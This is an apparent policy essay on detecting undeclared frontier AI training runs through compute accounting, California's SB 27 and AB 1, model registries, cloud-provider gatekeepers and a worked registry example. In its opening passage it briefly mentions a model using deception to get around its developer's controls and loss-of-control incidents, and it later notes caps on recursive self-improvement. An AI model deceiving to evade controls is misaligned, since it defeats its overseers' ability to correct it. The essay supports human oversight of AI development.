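Even here, the law may not have required a report. According to the National Law Review, the critical incidents that SB 53 covers include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), which introduces a bill to strengthen SB 53, says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the threshold. It adds that much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies' voluntary reports.

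### Accounting for the chips

To find out whether a known developer has trained an unreported model, an official could ask for an account of all its computing. Compute accounting compares the work a developer reports with the work its chips could have done.

The developer first lists its chips by type and site, with the hours each was available. It then assigns those hours to jobs, such as pre-training a particular model or answering customers. An auditor subtracts the assigned hours from the available hours and asks the developer about any remainder.

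The following invented accounts cover one month for a fleet of a million H100s.

| Reported use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Answering customers | 370 |
| Employees' use of finished models | 80 |
| Pre-training | 90 |
| Post-training | 60 |
| Experiments | 70 |
| Repairs and idle time | 45 |
| Unexplained | 15 |
| Total capacity | 730 |

A run of 10^26 operations needs about 70 million chip-hours, which is more than one month's unexplained time. Many auditors in other fields would let the 2% gap in this account pass, but in a fleet this large it could hide a frontier training run every five months. The auditor therefore has to add up the gaps from month to month.

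Chip-hours are also a safer unit than operations. Suppose the developer reports that its chips ran at 38% of top speed last year, when they ran at 40%. Outsiders would find it hard to dispute the difference, which amounts to 6.3 × 10^26 operations, enough for six runs at the threshold. The European Commission's 30% margin is reasonable for estimating the size of one declared run, but if applied to the whole fleet's output, it could hide almost 40 undeclared runs at the threshold.

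An auditor can check the accounts against records that the research team doesn't control. Purchase orders and rental contracts show how many chips the company has, and electricity bills show roughly how heavily it used them. The billing system shows how much computing customers paid for. If a company hid a 70-million-hour run in the first row of the table, only 300 million of the 370 million hours would match answers that customers received, and an auditor with access to the billing system should notice.

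### How honest-looking accounts can go wrong

The labels a developer gives its computing work are probably the hardest part to check. In reinforcement learning, the model writes huge numbers of answers for software to score, so for much of the time the chips do the same kind of work as when the model answers customers. Generating synthetic training data looks similar. A developer could also label training as "experiments", since every large run starts with small ones and nobody has defined when an experiment becomes the full training run.

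A developer could obscure a run even if it labeled every job accurately. It could perform ten experiments of 10^25 operations, starting each from the weights that the previous one produced. The final weights would be the product of 10^26 operations, but no single job would be that large. To notice this, the auditor needs to know which earlier weights each saved model came from and how much compute has gone into it in total, which a breakdown of chip-hours by category doesn't show.

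Shared clusters can also lead to ordinary mistakes in counting chips. Many developers rent some of their chips from cloud companies, some of which also train their own models at the same sites. If each developer reports only the chips it owns, the accounts leave out rented ones. If both the cloud company and the developer report the rented chips, they are counted twice, and a surplus in one account can hide a shortage in another. The auditor would have to match contracts between competing companies that may be reluctant to disclose them.

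Most of the account of how the chips were used also comes from the developer's own logs. Its scheduling software, which its engineers control, records which job ran on which chips. Invoices, meters and the random challenges to chips that Yonadav Shavit proposed would make falsifying the logs riskier, but none of them would show what a job was for.

Employees might tell outsiders about a secret training run. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report safety risks or violations, and it requires large developers to keep an anonymous internal reporting channel. However, Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection.

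### SB 27 and the monthly report

On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, legislators introduced two bills that would give outsiders a view of these companies' computing. State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, comes closest to compute accounting. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that frontier developers would publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide computing between safety research and advancing the technology, and that independent evaluators would verify them. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists the categories as risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. No state law in force requires anything similar.

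Those categories are too broad to identify a training run on their own. The fleet of a million H100s performs about 1.05 × 10^27 operations a month. If its owner reported using 40% of that for research and development, the total would be 4.2 × 10^26 operations, enough for one very large run, four at the American threshold, or thousands of experiments. A reader of the report could tell these apart only if the company also listed its runs.

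The evaluators would be in a better position, because verifying a total requires looking at some of the records behind it. How much they would find depends on their instructions. An evaluator who only checks that three percentages add up to 100 would miss a hidden run, while one who samples jobs and follows the weights might well find it. According to Focal News, Becker said that the cost of independent evaluation was still undecided and that the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which he didn't name.

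SB 27 would also use the figures to slow companies down. It would cap the share of computing that a developer can devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. It would also make developers wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter and could require developers to devote a minimum share of computing to risk mitigation. Before taking such steps, the office would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal.

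A cap makes honest accounting harder to get. If a company only has to report its research, it gains little beyond some good publicity by describing ordinary research as risk mitigation, but under a cap, the same label would let it run more of the research it wants. Companies could exploit many borderline cases. For example, a model that finds software flaws could help engineers protect their systems, but it could also write code for training the next model.

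A cap on the share of a fleet's computing used for self-improvement also allows more operations as the fleet grows. If the state set the cap at 20%, the example fleet could use about 2.5 × 10^27 operations a year for self-improvement. The company could double that figure without breaking the rule by doubling its fleet, even if it had bought every new chip to serve customers.

In *RTFB*, a commentary on both bills, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the pseudonymous commentator Roon has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its fractional compute caps but supports other parts of it. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but expects some very good objections to its main provisions. A year earlier, Mowshowitz would not have endorsed it for fear of clumsy or overly aggressive implementation, but now thinks delay is the greater risk because AI that builds better AI could be less than a year away.

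Supporters of SB 27 argue that competition stops companies from slowing down on their own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke beside Becker at the launch, said that basic safety practices exist but companies mostly don't follow them, because "nobody has the time" and none will risk falling behind. The attorney general and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsor the bill. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI also supports both bills, based on what he has heard about them.

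### AB 1 and evaluators inside the company

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would have the state assign independent evaluators to work inside each large frontier developer. In Illinois, by contrast, each company will hire its own auditor once a year.

An on-site evaluator who saw 50,000 chips busy for a week on a job called "experiment 12" could ask what it was for, look at the weights and talk to the engineers while the job was still running. An annual auditor would find the same job months later, perhaps after the engineers had left. An on-site evaluator could also have checked Anthropic's delay by looking at whether the pre-training job had started, without publishing anything about the model.

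AB 1 would also require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. SB 53 sets no such deadline. If AB 1 had been law in October, OpenAI would have had to assess its mathematical model before its employees used it. The assessment's date would have shown officials the latest the main training could have taken place. Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill does not mention a duty to give notice when a run starts, so officials would depend on the evaluators during training.

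AB 1 would cover more developers and models than SB 53. Mowshowitz gives its compute threshold as 10^25 operations. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever its revenue. That would include well-funded start-ups with almost no customers, which SB 53 treats as small, and companies that spend much less than the $1 billion a year in Anthropic's proposal.

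Some of this was in earlier drafts of SB 53. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments made to address opponents' concerns dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to issue certain regulations. Events since then have made the stricter version easier to defend.

AB 1 also responds to the summer's incidents. Companies would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger. Such incidents would include a loss of control like those OpenAI disclosed. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about it. These provisions would help officials learn about an unreleased model that had caused an incident, but they would not cover an unreported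 model that had caused none.

Placing evaluators inside companies also has difficulties. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall, familiar from banking and other supervised industries, is that an evaluator who spends every day with a company's engineers may come to see things their way or hope to work there next. Having the state assign evaluators prevents the company from choosing a lenient one, but doesn't remove this risk.

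Evaluators also need to understand training code well enough to question the people who wrote it. Few people can do that, and the companies want to hire most of them. An evaluator sees only the sites and records that the company reveals, so somebody still has to compare the company's list of sites with leases, chip purchases and data centre permits.

Another objection is that strict rules protect today's leading companies from competitors. Mowshowitz answers that the meaningful restrictions in both bills apply only to frontier labs, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. That seems right for the caps in SB 27, but less obviously so for AB 1, whose fixed costs would be a greater burden for a company spending $150 million a year than for one spending $20 billion.

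Both bills are still proposals and could change. The session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Governor Newsom and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra have both expressed support for new AI measures, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Their support improves the bills' chances, but a federal law that overrides state rules could still block the bills.

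### What Amodei proposed

In the statement announcing Anthropic's delay, Amodei outlined federal legislation for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

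Some of these measures would work only if officials knew about individual runs. The power to block training, like the suspension power in the FRONTIER Act, would need something like the planned-run notices of the 2023 order, or an evaluator who reports plans as well as results. Notice would also have to come early, because the example fleet could complete a run of 10^26 operations in under three days if it did nothing else, which is less time than most agencies would need to respond.

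Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the presidential adviser who also attacked Anthropic's draft bill in October, called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that its rivals must also follow, and it could probably meet them more easily than a newcomer could. But a company that wanted only an advantage would probably not ask for evaluators chosen by someone else, with access to its logs and the power to report an undeclared run.

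The waiting period would be the hardest part to verify, because someone has to establish when the model was finished, and developers keep adjusting their models long after pre-training. Anthropic has begun a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and it can decide for itself when the 14 days start. Under a law, a developer in a hurry could call a finished model a test version while using it to write code for its successor. To detect this, an evaluator would need logs of what the model had been asked to do, as well as the history of its weights.

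## Which features of trial registration could be carried over to training runs?

Trial registration relies on gatekeepers who ask for a registration number, a lighter method than stationing evaluators inside companies. To copy this for AI, an authority would have to find people whose cooperation developers need, and decide what the number would identify.

### Few runs, and few witnesses

A registry of frontier runs would have dozens of entries, compared with thousands in trial registries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. One official could read every entry and call every company that should have filed one. Frontier training also needs thousands of scarce chips, while a small drug trial can take place in an ordinary clinic.

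Other differences make concealment easier for an AI developer than for a drug sponsor. A drug trial involves many people outside the sponsor, such as participants, their doctors, pharmacists and often a contract research company, whereas a training run on a company's own chips may involve only its employees. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, points out that the outside professionals can lose their licence or go to prison for bad practice. The essay compares the two industries actor by actor and finds no standard AI counterpart for ethics committees, safety monitoring boards, public trial databases or journals.

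AI developers also have less to lose from secrecy than people who run clinical trials do. A drug company can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, and an academic gains little from a trial that nobody reads about. But a developer can profit from a secret model by using it to write software or help train the next model.

Here is how training runs compare with trials on the six conditions for exposing a missing entry:

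| Condition | Clinical trials | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear unit | One study, starting with the first participant | Fails today; a law could use the compute behind one set of weights |
| Entry before the start | The journals' rule requires it | Feasible, but no US law requires it |
| Public numbered record | Yes | Fails today; a short public entry could work |
| Gatekeepers | Ethics committees, funders, journals, regulators | Possible for rented chips and released models; none for internal models on a company's own chips |
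| Independent evidence | Ethics committee files, papers, publicity | Holds for large buildings, mostly fails for single runs |
| Enforcer who compares | Exists, but rarely looks for missing entries | Could be a small office, if others had to send it their records |

### The registries already on paper

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed that developers describe their largest models to the government in confidence, without handing over the models or the training data. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers could ask for proof of registration.

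McKernon and colleagues developed the idea in detail a year later. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, co-wrote both proposals, and the other two Carnegie authors collaborated on the second, so the agreement between the proposals is weaker support than it looks.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a similar bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a registry of publicly available frontier models.

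| | Hadfield and colleagues | McKernon and colleagues | U.S. Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Slightly above GPT-4 in size and capability | Above 10^26 operations, 100 trillion training tokens or 1 trillion active parameters; above 10^23 operations in high-risk fields | Any that perform very well at tasks posing serious risks, or could after modification |
| Entry due | Before deployment or use | Before public deployment | Before the model enters commerce |
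| Contents | Size, training methods, data, known capabilities | Also architecture, compute, security, test results, uses, monitoring after release | Mostly left to NIST |
| Who can read it | Government | Government; the public can check whether a model is registered | Not stated |
| Pressure to register | A ban on using unregistered models; penalties including removal from the registry | Duty on business users to check; fines as a share of turnover | Enforcement by the Attorney General, with no stated fine for failing to register |

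Both proposals draw on registries in other industries. Hadfield and colleagues mention registries of companies, securities brokers, holders of nuclear material and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. McKernon and colleagues add REACH, the EU's chemicals register, which covers substances that a company makes or imports more than one tonne of a year. That cutoff is rather like a compute threshold. The US pathogen programme is among their strictest examples. Laboratories must disclose who has access to which pathogens, and officials inspect the sites and check the backgrounds of key staff.

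Most of these registries list products for sale or materials in someone's possession. A training run, like a clinical trial, is an activity with a start date, so trial registries are a better guide to when a run should be registered. Nuclear material registries are a better model for tracking chips, because inspectors can count them.

Hadfield and colleagues also argue that a registry would help reveal people with bad motives, since responsible companies would register and evaders would attract scrutiny. That is plausible for a model on sale, because customers can ask for its registration, but it doesn't work for a secret model that nobody knows to ask about.

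### What would one entry cover?

AI training has no event as definite as the enrolment of a trial's first participant, because developers branch models, extend them and build new ones on top of them. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it and had grown to at least fifty by 2024, according to McKernon and colleagues.

Their solution comes from drug registration. The FDA lets a company register different strengths of a medicine together if the active ingredient is the same, but requires a separate entry if the company changes how the drug enters the body. A developer could likewise register a family of models, described by its most capable members. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the best earlier one by, for example, 20% in parameters, compute or training data, or by a similar margin on a test of a dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer would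 report only the version's name. A model released more than two years after the family's first registration would start a new family.

As worded, the rule allows a developer to advance in small steps. Suppose each version uses 19% more compute than the one before:

1.19^4 ≈ 2.0

If a full entry is required only when compute rises 20% above the previous version, a developer could double the compute over four new versions without filing one, by keeping each increase just under 20%. The twice-yearly updates that McKernon and colleagues also propose should eventually reveal this. Measuring the 20% from the last full entry would prevent it.

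The developer also decides which models belong to the same family. A reader commenting on an earlier review of registries, from the same project as McKernon and colleagues, warned that companies could misuse the power to decide what counts as a new version. The 2024 proposal partly addresses this by applying any requirement triggered by one model to its whole family. A developer that put all its models into one family would therefore have to protect the weakest as carefully as the strongest.

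Model families are a good unit for a registry of released models, but a better unit for training runs is probably the total compute used to produce one set of weights, including every earlier stage. A developer would open an entry when it committed chips to work that would bring the total to the threshold. A later model built on the same weights would have its own entry, which would give the parent model's entry number. Counting total compute would stop a developer from avoiding registration by dividing a run into a chain of smaller "experiments". If it had planned the whole series, it would have to open the entry before the first experiment.

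A distilled model would often still escape, but the entry for its teacher could at least list it.

Continuous training needs a further rule, because updates triggered by a percentage increase in operations would become rarer as the total grew. If a developer has put 10^27 operations into a model and adds 10^26 a month, a 20% increase takes two months. Once the total reaches 10^28, a 20% increase takes 20 months at the same rate. Requiring updates on a fixed date, such as the end of each quarter, would solve this.

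### Before the run or before the release

Developers could give notice before training, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes as a first step. As risks grew, regulators could ask for a risk assessment before training and eventually require approval, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

The registry proposals nevertheless would not require registration until deployment. McKernon and colleagues reason that a developer can't report a model's abilities before training it, or say exactly how much fine-tuning it will need. Developers also train many models that they never release, and registering each one would add paperwork. China's algorithm registry, which includes large language models, sets an even later deadline of 10 days after publication.

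McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that other industries register earlier. Companies must tell the FDA about a new drug before testing it on people, pesticide makers register before manufacture, and nuclear plants face review from the design stage. They think governments should eventually track AI models during development too, but expect this to require much more government capacity and cooperation from developers.

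Trial registries deal with unreliable early information more simply, by requiring very little of it. A trial's first entry describes the plan, and the results come later under the same registration number. A developer could likewise register a run's planned compute and start date, then add the measured compute and test results once available. If only runs above 10^26 operations had to be registered, the extra paperwork for unreleased models would be small.

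### A public entry with a sealed annex

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes the purpose of a registry as "legibility", the political scientist James Scott's term for what a state needs to know in order to govern. Hadfield would treat information about models the way tax offices treat a company's accounts, which they see but don't publish. Other laws could cover public transparency.

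Developers have a better case for secrecy than drug companies. A drug company usually has a patent, which protects the drug while making its composition public. Hadfield points out that AI companies protect their most advanced technology through trade secrets, and a trade secret loses its value once rivals know it. News of a competitor's run could also encourage companies to race. A company that learned its rival had started a run ten times larger than the last one might cut short its own safety tests to keep up.

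The registry's data could also be stolen. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, which affected 22.1 million records and which they attribute to hackers based in China. They also mention a nun and two pacifists who got past the guards at a facility holding 100 tons of enriched uranium. Governments keep some secrets well, but these failures are reasons to collect only the information officials will use.

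McKernon and colleagues would therefore keep nearly everything confidential. The public could search only for a particular model, to check whether its developer had registered it. This is enough for a customer but little help in finding a hidden run, because the searcher must already know about the model. By contrast, anyone can browse a trial registry by disease or sponsor and notice something odd.

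A short public entry with a sealed annex would be a reasonable compromise, and other rules already divide information this way. REACH makes a chemical's classification public but keeps its full composition confidential. Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, a developer could remove trade secrets from a published report if it explained the omission and sent the Commerce Department the full version. It could also postpone publication for a model it had deployed under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, as long as the department received the report on time.

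The public part of an entry for a training run could give the developer's name, the dates and a range for compute, such as 10^26 to 10^27 operations. With only about five frontier labs, even this would let rivals infer that a new model was a few months away. The authority could delay publication until the run ended, but then outsiders could not look up the entry while officials could still intervene.

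Delay would also give a developer time to change its account of the run, as some researchers have done with trial start dates. The authority could prevent this by immediately publishing a cryptographic hash of the full entry. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a text, and it changes if the text does. It reveals nothing useful about the entry, provided that the entry includes some random characters to stop rivals from guessing its contents.

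A public entry can also contain too little information to be useful. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of its AI systems, found that entries rarely specified how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. The company, dates and scale are the most useful fields for exposing a missing run, because an outsider can match them with other records.

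### Who could ask for a number?

Cloud providers are the closest equivalent to ethics committees, because a developer that rents chips has to approach them before training. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), providers could probably tell whether a customer was training a large model and how much compute it was using, but they couldn't tell what kind of data the model was being trained on without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues compare providers to airlines, which verify passengers' identities and can refuse to let them board.

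*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes requiring providers to verify customers' identities before supplying them with large amounts of compute. Asking for a registration number at the same time would add very little work.

It is less clear how many chip-hours a customer should be able to buy before providers ask for a registration number. If the cutoff were 20 million, a developer could avoid being asked by splitting a run of 70 million among four providers. If it were 5 million, the developer would need about 15 providers, which would be slow and awkward to coordinate. But a lower cutoff would also require more customers who aren't training frontier models to say what the chips were for.

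This check fails when the developer owns the chips. Heim and colleagues say a company should not escape the rules by calling its own computing "internal", and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that such companies could keep the same records as a provider would. But the company would still be checking its own registration number, like a drug company acting as its own ethics committee.

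Chip sellers could ask for a run's registration number even earlier, but a chip lasts for years and may be used for dozens of runs. The buyer couldn't give numbers for runs it hadn't planned yet. A seller could reasonably ask instead for a number identifying the buyer or the cluster, which would help officials learn who could train a frontier model.

The other parties that could check registration would usually do so after training. Both registry proposals rely mainly on business customers, who would face penalties for using an unregistered model. Good precedents are US employers, who have to check that new staff are allowed to work in the country, and pharmacies, which check that prescriptions for controlled substances come from licensed practitioners. Hadfield suggests that software could verify a model's registration each time it sends the model a request. Officials could then quickly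 stop customers from using a dangerous model by suspending its registration. Hadfield leaves open whether companies should have to check models that they use only internally.

Government departments could require registration in their purchasing contracts without waiting for a general law on AI. States might be able to do this even if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, since Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill preserves state procurement rules. Developers that wanted government customers would then have a reason to register. The requirement would be easier to enforce if the contract covered every frontier model the company had trained, including those it wasn't selling.

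An app platform such as Apple's could ask about registration when a company submits an app, but it would have to rely on the company's word about which model the app uses. Insurers could ask more searching questions. If a company hid a run when renewing its policy, the insurer might later refuse to pay for an accident. But a developer with billions in cash may not need the insurance.

Scientific journals would have little power to enforce notification of training runs, although they have been very effective at getting clinical trials registered. OpenAI posted its 722 mathematical manuscripts without any journal's approval, and the proofs were just as useful to mathematicians.

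| Gatekeeper | When it could ask | What it would see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Months or years before the run | Buyer and number of chips | Which runs the chips perform |
| Cloud provider | Before supplying the chips | Customer, chip-hours, probably the type of work | Developers' own chips; runs divided among providers |
| Insurer | When the policy comes up for renewal | The company's answers, perhaps its records | False answers; developers without insurance |
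| Government buyer | Before signing a contract | The model on offer, and others if the contract requires it | Developers that don't sell to governments |
| Business customer | Before use, or at every request | The model's name and number | Internal models |
| App platform | When a company submits an app | The app and the model named by the company | Internal models; services outside the platform |

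### Comparing the registry with other records

Most public evidence about AI training is about data centres rather than individual runs. A second bill from Senator Warner, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, would make that evidence more complete. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the bill would require every data centre with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts to report its electricity and water use each year, and federal agencies would publish the figures. New sites would file estimates at least 180 days before opening. Confidentiality clauses could not prevent disclosure, and knowing violations could cost up to $100,000 a day.

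The reports would reveal sites that satellite researchers had missed, but not what the chips computed. A 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's B200 chips could complete about a dozen runs of 10^26 operations a year. If the registry had no entry from the owner or its tenants, an official would have good reason to ask what they were doing. But a developer could stay below 25 megawatts by spreading one such run over four and a half months.

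Cloud contracts would be much better evidence. If providers had to send the authority a list of their largest contracts, officials could check it against the registry every month without many staff. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a proposed federal duty to test models before release would be only as strong as the testing agency's capacity to keep up, but checking a few dozen contracts is much less work than testing a frontier model.

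McKernon and colleagues want the government to run the registry itself, so that officials gain expertise and don't depend on the industry. They point to aviation, where the US regulator lets companies certify parts of their own aircraft and investigators linked Boeing crashes to shortcomings in certification.

Failing to file a registry entry also has to carry a penalty. The Senate bill sets a fine of at least $100,000 a day, but only for a provider that fails to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release. It states no fine for a provider that gives access but ignores the registry. Hadfield and colleagues propose removal from the registry as a minimum penalty for deceptive entries, but this would hurt a company that sells its model and not one that only uses it internally.

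### An entry for an imagined run

Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to train a language model with 600 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. Pre-training will take:

6 × (6 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^26 operations

Larkfield expects post-training to add 2 × 10^25, for a total of 2.0 × 10^26. It will rent 60,000 H100s for about 98 days, starting on 1 March 2027. Two weeks earlier it files this entry:

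| Field | Content | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | TR-2027-0012 | Everyone |
| Developer | Larkfield | Everyone |
| Date of filing | 15 February 2027 | Everyone |
| Start and expected end | March to June 2027 | Everyone |
| Compute | Between 10^26 and 10^27 operations | Everyone |
| Earlier weights | None | Everyone |
| Planned compute | 2.0 × 10^26 operations, with the calculation | Officials |
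| Hardware | 60,000 H100s at 40% of top speed; cloud provider and contract number | Officials |
| Security | How Larkfield will protect the weights, and who can copy them | Officials |
| Planned use | Internal research; release undecided | Officials |
| To add later | Measured compute, actual dates, test results | Officials |

An official can check the figures immediately. At 40% of their top speed, 60,000 H100s would complete 2.0 × 10^26 operations in 98 days, which agrees with the estimate from parameters and tokens. The annex leaves out the data centre's address because McKernon and colleagues warn that a list of locations could help saboteurs. If Larkfield later adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total rises by 25% and the company has to update the entry.

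Suppose Larkfield files nothing. In February it asks the cloud provider for about 140 million chip-hours. If the law requires the provider to ask for a registration number, the provider notices the missing entry two weeks before training begins and either refuses the order or reports it. Larkfield might give a number that belongs to another run, so the provider has to look up the public entry, which would show the wrong company or dates that don't match the contract.

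If Larkfield owns the chips, there is no provider to ask about the run. The chip seller may have recorded the company as the buyer of 60,000 chips, and the building draws about 96 megawatts, so the site would appear in the electricity reports under the Warner bill. An official who noticed that Larkfield had a large cluster but no registry entries could write to the company during training. But the official would have no evidence of this particular run, and Larkfield could answer that it used the chips for small experiments.

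Training ends in June, and Larkfield's engineers start using the model. An insurer might ask about unreleased models when Larkfield renews its policy in the autumn. If Larkfield decides to sell the model in January 2028, ten months after the run began, its business customers and any government buyers ask for the run's registration number.

By then Larkfield could register late, as the scientist in Shenzhen did, and give its customers a genuine registration number. The customers would notice only if the public entry showed the filing date next to the start date and the law specified what they should do about the difference. If Larkfield kept the model for its own use and had no insurer, nobody would ask for a number.
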